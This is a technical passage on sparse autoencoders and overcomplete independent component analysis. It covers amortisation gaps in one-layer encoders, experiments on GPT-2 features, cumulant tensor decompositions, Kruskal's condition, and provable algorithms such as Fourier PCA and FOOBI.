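In four dimensions, take the four coordinate vectors and $(1,1,1,1)$ as the columns of the mixing matrix. Any four of the five columns are independent, so the spark is 5 and the observation determines the sources when only two are active. Minimising the L1 norm always recovers them in this case, because every other solution has a larger norm. Any other solution differs from the true sources by a nonzero multiple $t$ of $(1,1,1,1,-1)$, which lowers the absolute values of the two active sources by at most $2|t|$ in total but raises those of the other three by $3|t|$.

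Now suppose the sources are non-negative and we estimate $s_1$ with the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\mathsf T}x)$. We need $w^{\mathsf T}a_1 = 1$ for the estimate to be right when only source 1 is active, and $w^{\mathsf T}a_j = 0$ for the other four columns for it to stay right when another source is also active. The coordinate vectors force $w = (1,0,0,0)$, but then $w^{\mathsf T}a_5 = 1$, so the output is positive whenever source 5 is active, even if source 1 is off. The weights $(1,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ fix this error, but with them the output can be zero when source 1 is active. For example, if source 1 has strength 1 and source 2 has strength 4, the value before the ReLU is $-\tfrac13$, so the encoder outputs 0.

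An iterative method can correct its first guess. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from $s = 0$ and repeats

$$s \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(s + \eta A^{\mathsf T}(x - As)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, setting it to zero if it would change sign. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are active with strength 1, so that $x = (1,1,0,0)$. The first step uses $A^{\mathsf T}x = (1,1,0,0,2)$, in which the inactive source 5 has the highest score. But source 5 would also contribute to the third and fourth dimensions, where the data are zero. The residual $x - As$ becomes negative there, and later steps push source 5 back down while sources 1 and 2 take over. Statisticians call this competition between possible causes explaining away.

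O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the failure is general. When up to $K \ge 2$ sources can be active, and the data have fewer dimensions than there are sources but enough for sparse recovery to be possible, a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover all such source vectors, even up to sign. The argument is the same as in the example. To recover all single sources and all pairs correctly, $WA$ would have to be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $WA$ has rank at most $d$, because the data have only $d$ dimensions.

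The theorem applies only to exact recovery of every sparse source vector in a single pass. It does not estimate the size of errors on typical data or cover encoders with several layers. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work proved high-probability recovery for random sources when the encoder starts close to the true dictionary.

Replacing the ReLU with a different function does not solve the problem either. Vafaii and colleagues consider sources that are either on or off, observed with Gaussian noise. If a source's column in the mixing matrix is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other column, no function of a single projection $w^{\mathsf T}x + b$ gives that source's correct posterior probability for every observation. How much another source counts as evidence depends on the rest of the evidence, and a single projection cannot preserve all of this information.

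### How large is the gap?

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources per observation. A generic matrix of this size has spark 9, so the uniqueness condition holds. They matched the estimated sources to the true ones and scored each method by the mean correlation between them, where 1 is perfect.

In the first experiment, encoders were trained directly on the true source values. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer before the output, scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder when that layer had 1,024 units. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 sources, 200 dimensions, 20 active sources and 500,000 training samples, so more training data would probably not have closed it.

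The second experiment addresses this question most closely, because it gave the methods the true matrix but not the source values. The MLPs scored nearly 10 percent higher than the one-layer encoder. The best results came from starting with the encoder's output and optimising the source values separately for each observation. When the methods also had to learn the matrix, sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher than the others on source values.

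Part of the difference between sparse coding and the one-layer encoder may come from a restriction on sign. O'Neill and colleagues describe the active sources as draws from a standard normal distribution, so about half of them are negative. The encoder ends in a ReLU and cannot output negative values, whereas their sparse coding objective allows them. The MLP's output passes through the same kind of nonlinearity, so its advantage over the one-layer encoder is better evidence for the theorem.

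They also trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 directions. They measured interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe each feature and a second copy predict from that description where the feature was active. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these predictions.

| Encoder | Normalised reconstruction error | Mean active features per token | Median F1 score |
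|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 (after removing tiny values) | about 0.6 |

The MLP did best on reconstruction and interpretability, but these results don't show that it recovered the true source values, which nobody knows for GPT-2. Iterative sparse coding, which the theorem favours, was no more interpretable than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not trained the sparse coding well.

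Later experiments disagree about how much a better encoder helps in practice. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used a faster version of ISTA on synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 sources. Given the true matrix, it achieved a mean correlation of at least 0.95 at every size. But when they applied it to an SAE's learned dictionary, it did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

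On real language models, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a clear benefit from keeping the dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and refits all the strengths after each addition. The study measured how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when reconstructions replace its activations. With the most compressed dictionaries, this score rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. The new encoder was much slower, processing about 13,000 tokens per second instead of 1.8 million. Better reconstruction does not prove better source recovery, because many wrong source vectors reconstruct an activation perfectly.

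### Which uses need the source values?

Some applications need only the matrix. Wang and Seigal note that in causal inference the matrix's entries describe how variables influence one another, and in image analysis its columns are the image components. In a language model, knowing a column $a_j$ is enough to compare it with directions in another model, calculate its direct effect on the output words, or steer the model by adding a multiple of $a_j$ to an activation.

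To say that a feature is active on a particular token, or to remove its contribution $a_js_j$, one needs the value of $s_j$ for that token. If a monitor for deceptive text used such a feature, the $(2,2)$ example would be a false alarm, because two harmless features together produce the same observation as the monitored feature would alone, even though it is off. How often a feature is active across a corpus is easier to determine, because it depends only on the distribution of the source. The data can determine that distribution under Eriksson and Koivunen's uniqueness conditions, even when the individual values remain ambiguous.

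Naming a feature usually requires source values as well as its direction, because the direction has no label. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten tokens on which each feature was most active and the words that its direction made more or less likely. Rough estimates of the source values may be enough to find the most active tokens, but they are less reliable for deciding whether a weak feature is present on a single token.

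## How do higher-order cumulants reveal more directions than dimensions?

Two microphones give only three distinct second-order statistics, two variances and one covariance. They give five distinct fourth-order cumulants and seven sixth-order ones, and the number keeps growing with the order. Each is a simple function of the columns of the mixing matrix. A high enough order can therefore give more equations than unknowns, even when there are more sources than dimensions.

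### The cumulant identity

The order-$k$ cumulant tensor of $x$, written $\mathcal K_k(x)$, is an array with $k$ indices that holds the joint cumulants of every choice of $k$ observed variables. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, define its entries as derivatives at zero:

$$\mathcal K_k(x)_{i_1\dots i_k} = \frac{\partial^k}{\partial t_{i_1}\cdots\partial t_{i_k}}\log E\big[\exp(t^{\mathsf T}x)\big]\Big|_{t=0}.$$

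For a mixture $x = As$ of independent sources, the logarithm splits into a sum of terms $K_j(t^{\mathsf T}a_j)$, where $K_j(\tau) = \log E[e^{\tau s_j}]$. Differentiating term $j$ with respect to $t_i$ replaces $K_j$ by its derivative and multiplies the term by $a_{ij}$, the $i$-th entry of $a_j$. After $k$ derivatives, setting $t = 0$ leaves the $k$-th derivative of $K_j$ at zero, which is the cumulant $\kappa_k(s_j)$. Hence

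$$\mathcal K_k(x)_{i_1\dots i_k} = \sum_{j=1}^m\kappa_k(s_j)\,a_{i_1j}\cdots a_{i_kj}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal K_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m\kappa_k(s_j)\,a_j^{\otimes k}.$$

The tensor power $a_j^{\otimes k}$ is the array of all products of $k$ entries of $a_j$. The identity holds for any number of sources. If the moment generating function is infinite, the characteristic function gives the same identity, as long as the $k$-th moments exist.

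For $k = 2$ and sources of variance one, the identity is the familiar $C = AA^{\mathsf T}$. For any $k$, multiplying every index by a vector $u$ and summing gives the $k$-th cumulant of the projection $u^{\mathsf T}x$:

$$\kappa_k(u^{\mathsf T}x) = \sum_{j=1}^m\kappa_k(s_j)\,(u^{\mathsf T}a_j)^k.$$

Each term in the tensor identity has rank one, meaning that it is an outer product of vectors. A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible. Here the decomposition is symmetric because each term multiplies a vector by itself. Decomposing the cumulant tensor gives the mixing matrix if the sum in the identity is the shortest one that produces the tensor and the only one of that length.

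### Matrices and tensors

Matrices never satisfy the second condition once there are two terms. We have already seen this for the covariance, where $AQ$ fits as well as $A$ for every orthogonal $Q$. Koiran and Oliveira (2025), in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, give a version that does not need symmetry:

$$u_1v_1^{\mathsf T} + u_2v_2^{\mathsf T} = u_1(v_1+v_2)^{\mathsf T} + (u_2-u_1)v_2^{\mathsf T}.$$

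The right side adds $u_1v_2^{\mathsf T}$ to the first term and subtracts it from the second. If the two terms also have third factors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the same exchange adds $u_1\otimes v_2\otimes w_1$ and subtracts $u_1\otimes v_2\otimes w_2$. These cancel only if $w_1 = w_2$, so the exchange fails unless the third factors are collinear.

### Linearly independent columns

If the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, a short argument shows that the decomposition is unique. Take $m = d$ and suppose that every source has a non-zero third cumulant. Multiplying the third index of $\mathcal K_3(x)$ by a vector $v$ and summing gives the matrix

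$$T(v) = \sum_j\kappa_3(s_j)\,(v^{\mathsf T}a_j)\,a_ja_j^{\mathsf T} = AD_vA^{\mathsf T},$$

where $D_v$ is diagonal. For a second vector $w$,

$$T(v)\,T(w)^{-1} = A\,D_vD_w^{-1}A^{-1}.$$

The columns of $A$ are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The source cumulants cancel, so the eigenvalues are $(v^{\mathsf T}a_j)/(w^{\mathsf T}a_j)$. Since no two columns are collinear, the eigenvalues are all different for almost every choice of $v$ and $w$, which determines the eigenvectors up to scale.

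Suppose another matrix $B$ gives the same tensor with at most $d$ terms. Since $T(w)$ has rank $d$, $B$ must have $d$ independent columns. By the same calculation, these columns are eigenvectors of the same matrix, so they match the columns of $A$ up to order and scale. If there are fewer sources than dimensions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

The method is usually named after Robert Jennrich. Koiran and Oliveira point out that he did not discover it, and that Leurgans, Ross and Abel seem to have published it first, in 1993.

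Fourth-order cumulants work in the same way if we fix two indices. In the example from the first section, the sources were uniform and the columns were $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$. Let $T_{11}$ hold the cumulants $\mathrm{cum}(x_1,x_1,x_i,x_j)$ and $T_{22}$ the cumulants $\mathrm{cum}(x_2,x_2,x_i,x_j)$. Then

$$T_{11} = -1.2\begin{pmatrix}97&43\\43&25\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{22} = -1.2\begin{pmatrix}25&19\\19&17\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{11}T_{22}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}13&-12\\4&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

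The last matrix has eigenvectors $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$, with eigenvalues 1 and 9. The eigenvectors are the columns of $A$ up to scale, and we found them without whitening the data.

The general form of Jennrich's theorem allows three different sets of vectors. The first two sets must be linearly independent, but in the third it is enough that no two vectors are collinear. This makes the theorem useful for overcomplete mixtures. Group the five indices of $\mathcal K_5(x)$ as two, two and one, so that each term becomes

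$$\kappa_5(s_j)\;(a_j\otimes a_j)\otimes(a_j\otimes a_j)\otimes a_j.$$

Now only the products $a_j\otimes a_j$ of the columns with themselves need to be linearly independent, and they lie in a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$. For example, the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are linearly dependent but have linearly independent products. In ten dimensions, fifth-order cumulants can therefore determine 55 generic columns if every source has a nonzero fifth cumulant.

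### Kruskal's condition

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal found a condition that covers many more cases. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number $\rho$ such that every set of $\rho$ columns is linearly independent. (If the columns are dependent, it is one less than the spark.) Take a tensor with three indices, written as a sum of $m$ rank-one terms, and let $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ be the k-ranks of the three matrices that hold the factors. Kruskal's theorem says that the decomposition is unique if

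$$\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3 \ge 2m + 2.$$

For a tensor with $k$ indices, the right side of the condition becomes $2m + k - 1$. All the factor matrices of a cumulant tensor equal $A$, so at order four the condition is $4\rho \ge 2m + 3$. A generic matrix with ten rows and at least ten columns has k-rank 10. Third-order cumulants then determine up to 14 columns, and fourth-order cumulants up to 18.

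Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026), in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, give a proof that explains the numbers. With 14 generic columns in ten dimensions, a column's term disappears from $T(v)$ when $v$ is perpendicular to that column. A non-zero $v$ can be perpendicular to at most nine columns, and when it is perpendicular to nine, five terms remain and $T(v)$ has rank 5. Any other non-zero $v$ leaves $n$ terms, with $n$ between 6 and 14, and the rank is then at least the smaller of $n$ and $20-n$, so at least 6. We can compute the rank of $T(v)$ without knowing $A$, so we can find the vectors perpendicular to nine columns from the tensor alone and use them to reconstruct the columns. With 15 columns the argument fails, because nine zeros leave rank 6, while the lower bound for other vectors drops to 5.

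*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. Bhargava and colleagues call the condition tight, so a weaker inequality on the k-ranks alone would not guarantee uniqueness. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces k-ranks with ordinary ranks and proves uniqueness in some cases that Kruskal's condition does not cover.

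Fourth-order cumulants often determine more columns than Kruskal's condition guarantees. Arrange them in a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, with the first two indices labelling the rows and the last two the columns:

$$F = \sum_j\kappa_4(s_j)\,\alpha_j\alpha_j^{\mathsf T},$$

where the vector $\alpha_j$ lists the entries of $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. If the $\alpha_j$ are linearly independent and no fourth cumulant is zero, $F$ has rank $m$ and its columns span the same space as the $\alpha_j$. The terms of a rival decomposition of the same length must span this space too. So for every rival column $b$, the matrix $bb^{\mathsf T}$ lies in the span of the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. Wang and Seigal's condition for one Gaussian source was that this span contains no such matrix except those from the columns of $A$. The same condition therefore guarantees that the fourth-order cumulants determine $A$.

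The $4\times6$ matrix from the earlier section on overcomplete mixtures has k-rank 3. Kruskal's condition does not apply because it would need $4\times3 \ge 15$. But the matrix passes Wang and Seigal's condition, and fourth-order cumulants determine all six columns. In ten dimensions, a generic matrix passes with up to 45 columns. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) gives the same limit for a related test by Iarrobino and Kanev.

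### Almost every mixing matrix

Counting equations suggests a still higher limit. A symmetric tensor of order $k$ in $d$ dimensions has $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$ distinct entries. A sum of $m$ terms has $md$ unknowns, if we absorb the size of each cumulant into the length of its column. So we might expect uniqueness to be possible when

$$m < \frac1d\binom{d+k-1}{k}.$$

Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, completed the proof that this is correct for every order from three upwards. Below the limit, a generic sum of $m$ terms has no other decomposition of the same length, with three exceptions:

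- nine terms in six dimensions at order three
- eight terms in four dimensions at order four
- nine terms in three dimensions at order six

Each exception has exactly two decompositions over the complex numbers. The same three mathematicians showed in their 2016 paper that the theorem also holds for real tensors, but they did not know how many of the two decompositions are real in the exceptional cases.

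In ten dimensions, a fourth-order tensor has 715 distinct entries, so the limit is 71.5. Fourth-order cumulants determine almost every mixing matrix with up to 71 columns. With 72 columns there are 720 unknowns and only 715 equations, so the decompositions form continuous families. The generic rank, which is the number of terms needed to write a generic tensor of this size, is also 72. James Alexander and André Hirschowitz proved that rounding the limit up gives the generic rank in all but four cases, which need one more term: order four in three, four or five dimensions, and order three in five dimensions.

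Kruskal's 18 is much lower than 71, but his condition can be used to prove uniqueness for a particular matrix. The generic theorem shows only that exceptions have measure zero, not whether a given matrix is one of them. Kruskal's condition can take a long time to check, however. For 90 vectors in ten dimensions, Chiantini and colleagues estimate that testing every set of ten would take about six days at ten billion operations per second. Testing only for collinear pairs, which is all Jennrich's theorem requires for its third set of vectors, would take microseconds.

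### Three columns in a plane

Three speakers and two microphones show what an order that is too low leaves open. Let the columns again be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with Laplace sources of variance one. The fourth cumulant of a projection is

$$3\big(u_1^4 + u_2^4 + (u_1+u_2)^4\big) = 6\,(u_1^2+u_1u_2+u_2^2)^2,$$

and its variance is $2(u_1^2+u_1u_2+u_2^2)$. Dividing the first by the square of the second gives an excess kurtosis of 1.5 in every direction. In whitened coordinates, the three columns lie along lines 60 degrees apart, and rotating all three together changes neither the covariance nor the fourth-order cumulants. For example, a rotation by 90 degrees gives the columns

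$$\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(1,2),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt3}(2,1),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt3}(1,-1).$$

Sixth-order cumulants distinguish the two matrices. In whitened coordinates, the sixth cumulant of a projection with variance one is about 9.17 along a column and 7.5 halfway between two columns.

The fourth-order ambiguity does not depend on the equal kurtoses in this example, because three columns in a plane have six unknown entries and only five fourth-order cumulants to match. The problem also occurs in higher dimensions when three columns of a large mixing matrix lie in one plane, as when one is the sum of the other two. We can then replace their three terms with others without changing the rest of the sum.

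If no two columns of a matrix are collinear, its k-rank is at least 2, so Kruskal's condition holds whenever $2k \ge 2m + k - 1$, which simplifies to $k \ge 2m-1$. Three columns therefore require order five at most, or order six if the sources are symmetric, because their odd cumulants are zero. In two dimensions, $2m-1$ is also the lowest order that works for generic columns. Finding the columns for a hundred speakers with two microphones from a single cumulant tensor would require order 199.

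### The size of the tensor

The number of columns that cumulants can determine and the number of cumulants both grow quickly with the order. The table gives both for ten dimensions, assuming that every source has a nonzero cumulant at the given order. The figures for Kruskal's condition use the best grouping of indices.

| Order | Distinct cumulants | Columns guaranteed by Kruskal's condition (generic $A$) | Columns determined for almost every $A$ |
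|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 715 | 18 | 71 |
| 5 | 2,002 | 59 | 200 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 81 | 500 |

Third-order cumulants in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small would determine almost every matrix with up to 98,688 columns, four times the size of the dictionaries described earlier. There are about 76 million of these cumulants. If the sources are symmetric, the third-order tensor is zero and we need the fourth order, which has 14.6 billion distinct cumulants and takes up 58 gigabytes at four bytes each. A sixth-order tensor would take up more than a petabyte.

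A unique decomposition may still be hard to compute. Before *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem* (2024), no efficient method could decompose generic third-order tensors with even one percent more terms than dimensions. At order four, the uniqueness limit grows like $d^3/24$, but the polynomial-time method in *Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2015) handles a number of sources proportional to $d^2$.

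### Zero and infinite cumulants

If $\kappa_k(s_j) = 0$, the term for source $j$ is missing from the order-$k$ tensor, so the decomposition returns only the other columns. This happens to every symmetric source at odd orders, and to the three-point source from the second section at order four.

If one source has a zero $k$-th cumulant, its column is missing from the order-$k$ cumulants. In a whitened square mixture, that column can still be recovered because it is the only direction perpendicular to all the others. Ribot and colleagues conclude that the order-$k$ cumulants determine such a mixture if and only if at most one source has a zero $k$-th cumulant. Comon's condition has the same form, but requires that at most one source be Gaussian.

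In overcomplete mixtures, the covariance can determine a column that the fourth-order cumulant misses. Wang and Seigal prove that the second- and fourth-order cumulants together determine a generic matrix with up to $d(d-1)/2$ columns if one source is Gaussian and the others have non-zero fourth cumulants. The fourth-order tensor gives all columns but the last, and by their criterion, only one choice of the last column fits the covariance. Their argument also works if the last source is non-Gaussian with a zero fourth cumulant. If two columns are missing, the covariance cannot separate them, and we have to try cumulants of another order.

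Every non-Gaussian source whose moments all exist has non-zero cumulants at arbitrarily high orders. If only finitely many were non-zero, the logarithm of its moment generating function would be a polynomial and, by Marcinkiewicz's theorem, the source would be Gaussian. From order $2m-1$ upwards, Kruskal's condition holds for any matrix without collinear columns, so each column appears in some tensor with a unique decomposition, though different sources may need different orders.

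Heavy-tailed sources may lack the higher-order cumulants needed to tell two mixing matrices apart. Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of 6, but its fifth and higher absolute moments are infinite. If the three speakers in the two-microphone example have sources of this kind, scaled to variance one, the original and rotated matrices give the same covariances and fourth-order cumulants, and the third-order cumulants are zero. The two matrices therefore agree on every cumulant that exists. By Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem, the two mixtures still have different distributions, so unlimited data could tell them apart, but no method based only on cumulants could. This problem is easy to miss because one can always compute a sixth-order cumulant from a finite sample, even though the result does not converge as the sample grows.

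## Which algorithms provably recover an overcomplete mixing matrix?

Fourier PCA (2013) provably recovers almost every mixing matrix with up to $d(d+1)/2$ columns. The number of observations it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem, but still far too large to be practical. Faster methods either make stronger assumptions about the columns or are proven to work only when the statistics are known exactly.

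### Power iteration

Suppose the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors and all sources have the same fourth cumulant $\kappa$. Tensor power iteration starts from a unit vector $v$, multiplies three of the four indices of the cumulant tensor by $v$ and rescales the result to length one:

$$v \leftarrow \kappa\sum_j(a_j^{\mathsf T}v)^3\,a_j, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Each round cubes the coefficients of $v$ along the columns, so a ratio of 0.75 between the two largest falls to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. The kurtosis version of FastICA computes the same update on whitened data by averaging over the observations, without storing the tensor.

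There are at most $d$ perpendicular columns in $d$ dimensions. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, concluded that power iteration could not extend to overcomplete mixtures. Its difficulty there is interference between columns. If all columns have length one and $v$ starts exactly at $a_1$, the update gives

$$a_1 + \sum_{j\neq1}(a_j^{\mathsf T}a_1)^3\,a_j$$

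times $\kappa$, which generally points in a different direction. The earlier example with two microphones and three Laplace sources is an extreme case. In whitened coordinates, the fourth cumulant is the same in every direction, so the update returns whatever $v$ it started from.

In high dimensions the interference can be much weaker, because random directions are nearly perpendicular and cubing makes small inner products even smaller. For $m$ random unit columns, the sum over the columns unrelated to $v$ is about $(3m/d^2)\,v$ on average. This sum points along $v$, so it tends to keep $v$ where it is, and it is small compared with a nearby column's contribution only if $m$ is much smaller than $d^2$.

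With 24,576 random columns in 768 dimensions, the background is about $0.125\,v$. Near a column, each round therefore shrinks the angle by a factor of about nine instead of cubing it, and the iteration stops a degree or two away from the column. From a random start, the best-aligned column contributes a vector of length about 0.004, while the other columns together contribute a random perpendicular vector of length about 0.03, so the first steps are mostly noise.

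Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin proved in 2015 that power iteration works for overcomplete mixtures if the columns are incoherent, meaning that their inner products are about as small as those of random vectors. Given a rough initial estimate of each column, the fourth-order version can handle any number of sources that grows more slowly than $d^2$. Without such estimates, they choose starting points from the singular vectors of slices of the tensor, and the guarantee covers only up to a constant multiple of $d$ sources.

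### Fourier PCA

Goyal and colleagues avoid both the starting points and the incoherence. They use the Hessian of the log characteristic function, the matrix of second derivatives from the direct proof of Comon's theorem:

$$H(u) = A\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\psi_1''(a_1^{\mathsf T}u),\dots,\psi_m''(a_m^{\mathsf T}u)\big)\,A^{\mathsf T}.$$

Up to sign, $H(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the data after giving each observation the complex weight $e^{iu^{\mathsf T}x}$ and normalising. If $A$ is square and invertible, its columns are the eigenvectors of $H(u)H(v)^{-1}$ for two random points $u$ and $v$, as in Jennrich's method. $H(0)$ is minus the ordinary covariance, so the square version of Fourier PCA implicitly uses $v = 0$ when it whitens the data before computing the eigenvectors of $H(u)$ for one random $u$.

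Sampling error can mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together, so most of the proof shows that a random $u$ keeps the eigenvalues apart. Goyal and colleagues approximate each $\psi_j''$ by a polynomial and show that a polynomial of a Gaussian variable rarely lands near any given value. For a polynomial of degree $k$ with leading coefficient 1 and a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of landing within $\epsilon$ of a given value is at most $4k\epsilon^{1/k}/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$.

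If every source has a non-zero cumulant at some order between three and $k$, this argument gives an upper bound on the number of observations needed in the square case that grows like $d^{2k^2+2}$, or $d^{34}$ for $k = 4$. The algorithm may need far fewer. But *Max vs Min* (2014) describes the polynomial-time algorithms of that period as impractical even in moderately high dimensions, because their time and sample requirements grow so quickly.

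An overcomplete $A$ has no inverse, so the quotient of two Hessians no longer gives its columns. The solution is to take fourth derivatives and arrange them in a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, as in the previous section:

$$F(u) = \sum_j\psi_j''''(a_j^{\mathsf T}u)\,\alpha_j\alpha_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

The vector $\alpha_j$ again lists the entries of $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. If these vectors are linearly independent, the algorithm can treat them as the columns of a new mixing matrix:

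1. Estimate $F$ at two random points $u$ and $v$.
2. Find the $m$-dimensional space that the columns of $F(u)$ span, and restrict both matrices to it.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of $F(u)F(v)^{-1}$ on that space, which are the $\alpha_j$ up to scale.
4. Reshape each eigenvector into a $d\times d$ matrix and find the closest matrix of rank one, which gives $a_j$.

The three Laplace sources with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ show what the random points achieve. For a Laplace source of variance one,

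$$\psi''''(t) = \frac{12\,(t^4-12t^2+4)}{(t^2+2)^4}.$$

At $u = 0$, all three weights in $F(u)$ equal 3, the fourth cumulant. At $u = (0.5, 0.2)$, the values of $a_j^{\mathsf T}u$ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and the weights are 0.50, 2.44 and $-0.51$. Dividing the second set of weights by the first gives 0.17, 0.81 and $-0.17$, which are all different, so the quotient has exactly three eigenvectors up to scale, one for each column. The fourth-order cumulants alone could not determine these columns, but fourth derivatives away from zero can because they also depend on the higher cumulants.

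The Student's $t$ sources with five degrees of freedom from the previous section have no fifth or higher cumulants. Their characteristic functions still have fourth derivatives, so by the same reasoning Fourier PCA would recover the columns from the exact distribution. The finite-sample theorem doesn't cover these sources because at this order it assumes finite eighth moments.

One can easily check whether the $\alpha_j$ of a given matrix are linearly independent. If they are not, higher derivatives may help. Goyal and colleagues point out that for every matrix without collinear columns, some finite order works. But that order can be high. For example, ten sources and two microphones require eighteenth derivatives.

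For overcomplete mixtures, the sample bound is polynomial in $m^k$ and several other quantities, where $k$ exceeds the order of a non-zero cumulant of each source. With fourth derivatives, that cumulant must have order five or more, so $k$ is at least 6. The bound also grows as the $\alpha_j$ approach linear dependence. Goyal and colleagues believe this was the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a finite-sample guarantee. The guarantee also holds with Gaussian noise of unknown covariance.

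### FOOBI

An earlier algorithm from signal processing, FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification), uses only fourth-order cumulants. Lieven De Lathauwer, Joséphine Castaing and Jean-François Cardoso published it in 2007. FOOBI starts from $F(0) = \sum_j\kappa_4(s_j)\,\alpha_j\alpha_j^{\mathsf T}$ and assumes all the kurtoses are positive, so we can absorb them into the lengths of the $\alpha_j$.

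An eigendecomposition then gives a matrix $H$ with $m$ columns such that $F(0) = HH^{\mathsf T}$. The matrix with columns $\alpha_j$ must equal $HQ$ for some orthogonal $m\times m$ matrix $Q$. Whitening leaves the same ambiguity in the square case, except that the rotation there acts in $d$ dimensions instead of $m$.

FOOBI finds $Q$ by using the fact that each $\alpha_j$ reshapes into a matrix of rank one. A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its $2\times2$ minors (the determinants of its $2\times2$ submatrices) are zero. For a combination $\sum_j\lambda_ja_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$, Wang and Seigal write the minor with rows $k,k'$ and columns $l,l'$ as

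$$\sum_{i<j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,(a_{ki}a_{k'j}-a_{k'i}a_{kj})(a_{li}a_{l'j}-a_{l'i}a_{lj}).$$

The minors are linear in the products $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ with $i \neq j$. If the coefficients of different products are linearly independent, all the minors vanish only when every product is zero, so at most one $\lambda_j$ is non-zero.

We do not know the $\lambda_j$, but we can write any combination of the columns of $H$ as $Hc$. The minors of $Hc$ are linear in the entries of $cc^{\mathsf T}$. FOOBI replaces $cc^{\mathsf T}$ with an arbitrary symmetric matrix $M$ and solves the resulting linear equations. The solutions are exactly the matrices $QDQ^{\mathsf T}$ with $D$ diagonal, so their common eigenvectors are the columns of $Q$.

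The independence condition limits the number of sources, because the number of products, $m(m-1)/2$, cannot exceed $d^2(d^2-1)/12$, the dimension of the space spanned by the minors of a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix. This allows at most 41 sources when $d=10$, and about $0.41d^2$ when $d$ is large. The condition also implies Wang and Seigal's criterion for one Gaussian source, so it gives a sufficient test for that criterion that runs in polynomial time. The $4\times6$ matrix from the earlier examples passes this test because its minors let us isolate all 15 products.

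Given exact cumulants, FOOBI recovers the columns of the mixing matrix exactly. Goyal and colleagues note that its analysis does not cover finite-sample error, and that its condition on the matrix is stronger than theirs.

### Semidefinite methods

A semidefinite program maximises a linear function over symmetric matrices that satisfy linear constraints and have no negative eigenvalues. These problems are convex, so standard methods can find the global optimum.

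The sum-of-squares method turns a search for vectors into a semidefinite program. It solves for numbers that could be the moments of a random vector concentrated on the columns. It checks them only up to a fixed degree, by requiring every squared polynomial to have a non-negative expected value. Tengyu Ma, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer showed in 2016 that this approach decomposes random third-order tensors with up to about $d^{1.5}$ terms in polynomial time. They also proved that it tolerates errors in overcomplete fourth-order tensors if the columns include a small random perturbation. Their programs involve moments of higher degree than the tensor, so they grow very quickly with the dimension.

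Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, use a much smaller program. Their algorithm, OverICA, needs only second derivatives. The Hessian of the logarithm of the moment generating function at a point $t$ is a weighted sum of the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$, with weights that depend on $t$. Hessians at enough random points therefore span the same space $\mathcal W$ as these matrices. To find one column, OverICA picks a matrix $G$ and solves

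$$\max_B\ \langle G,B\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad B\in\mathcal W,\quad \mathrm{tr}(B)=1,\quad B\succeq0,$$

where $\langle G,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and $B\succeq0$ means that $B$ has no negative eigenvalues.

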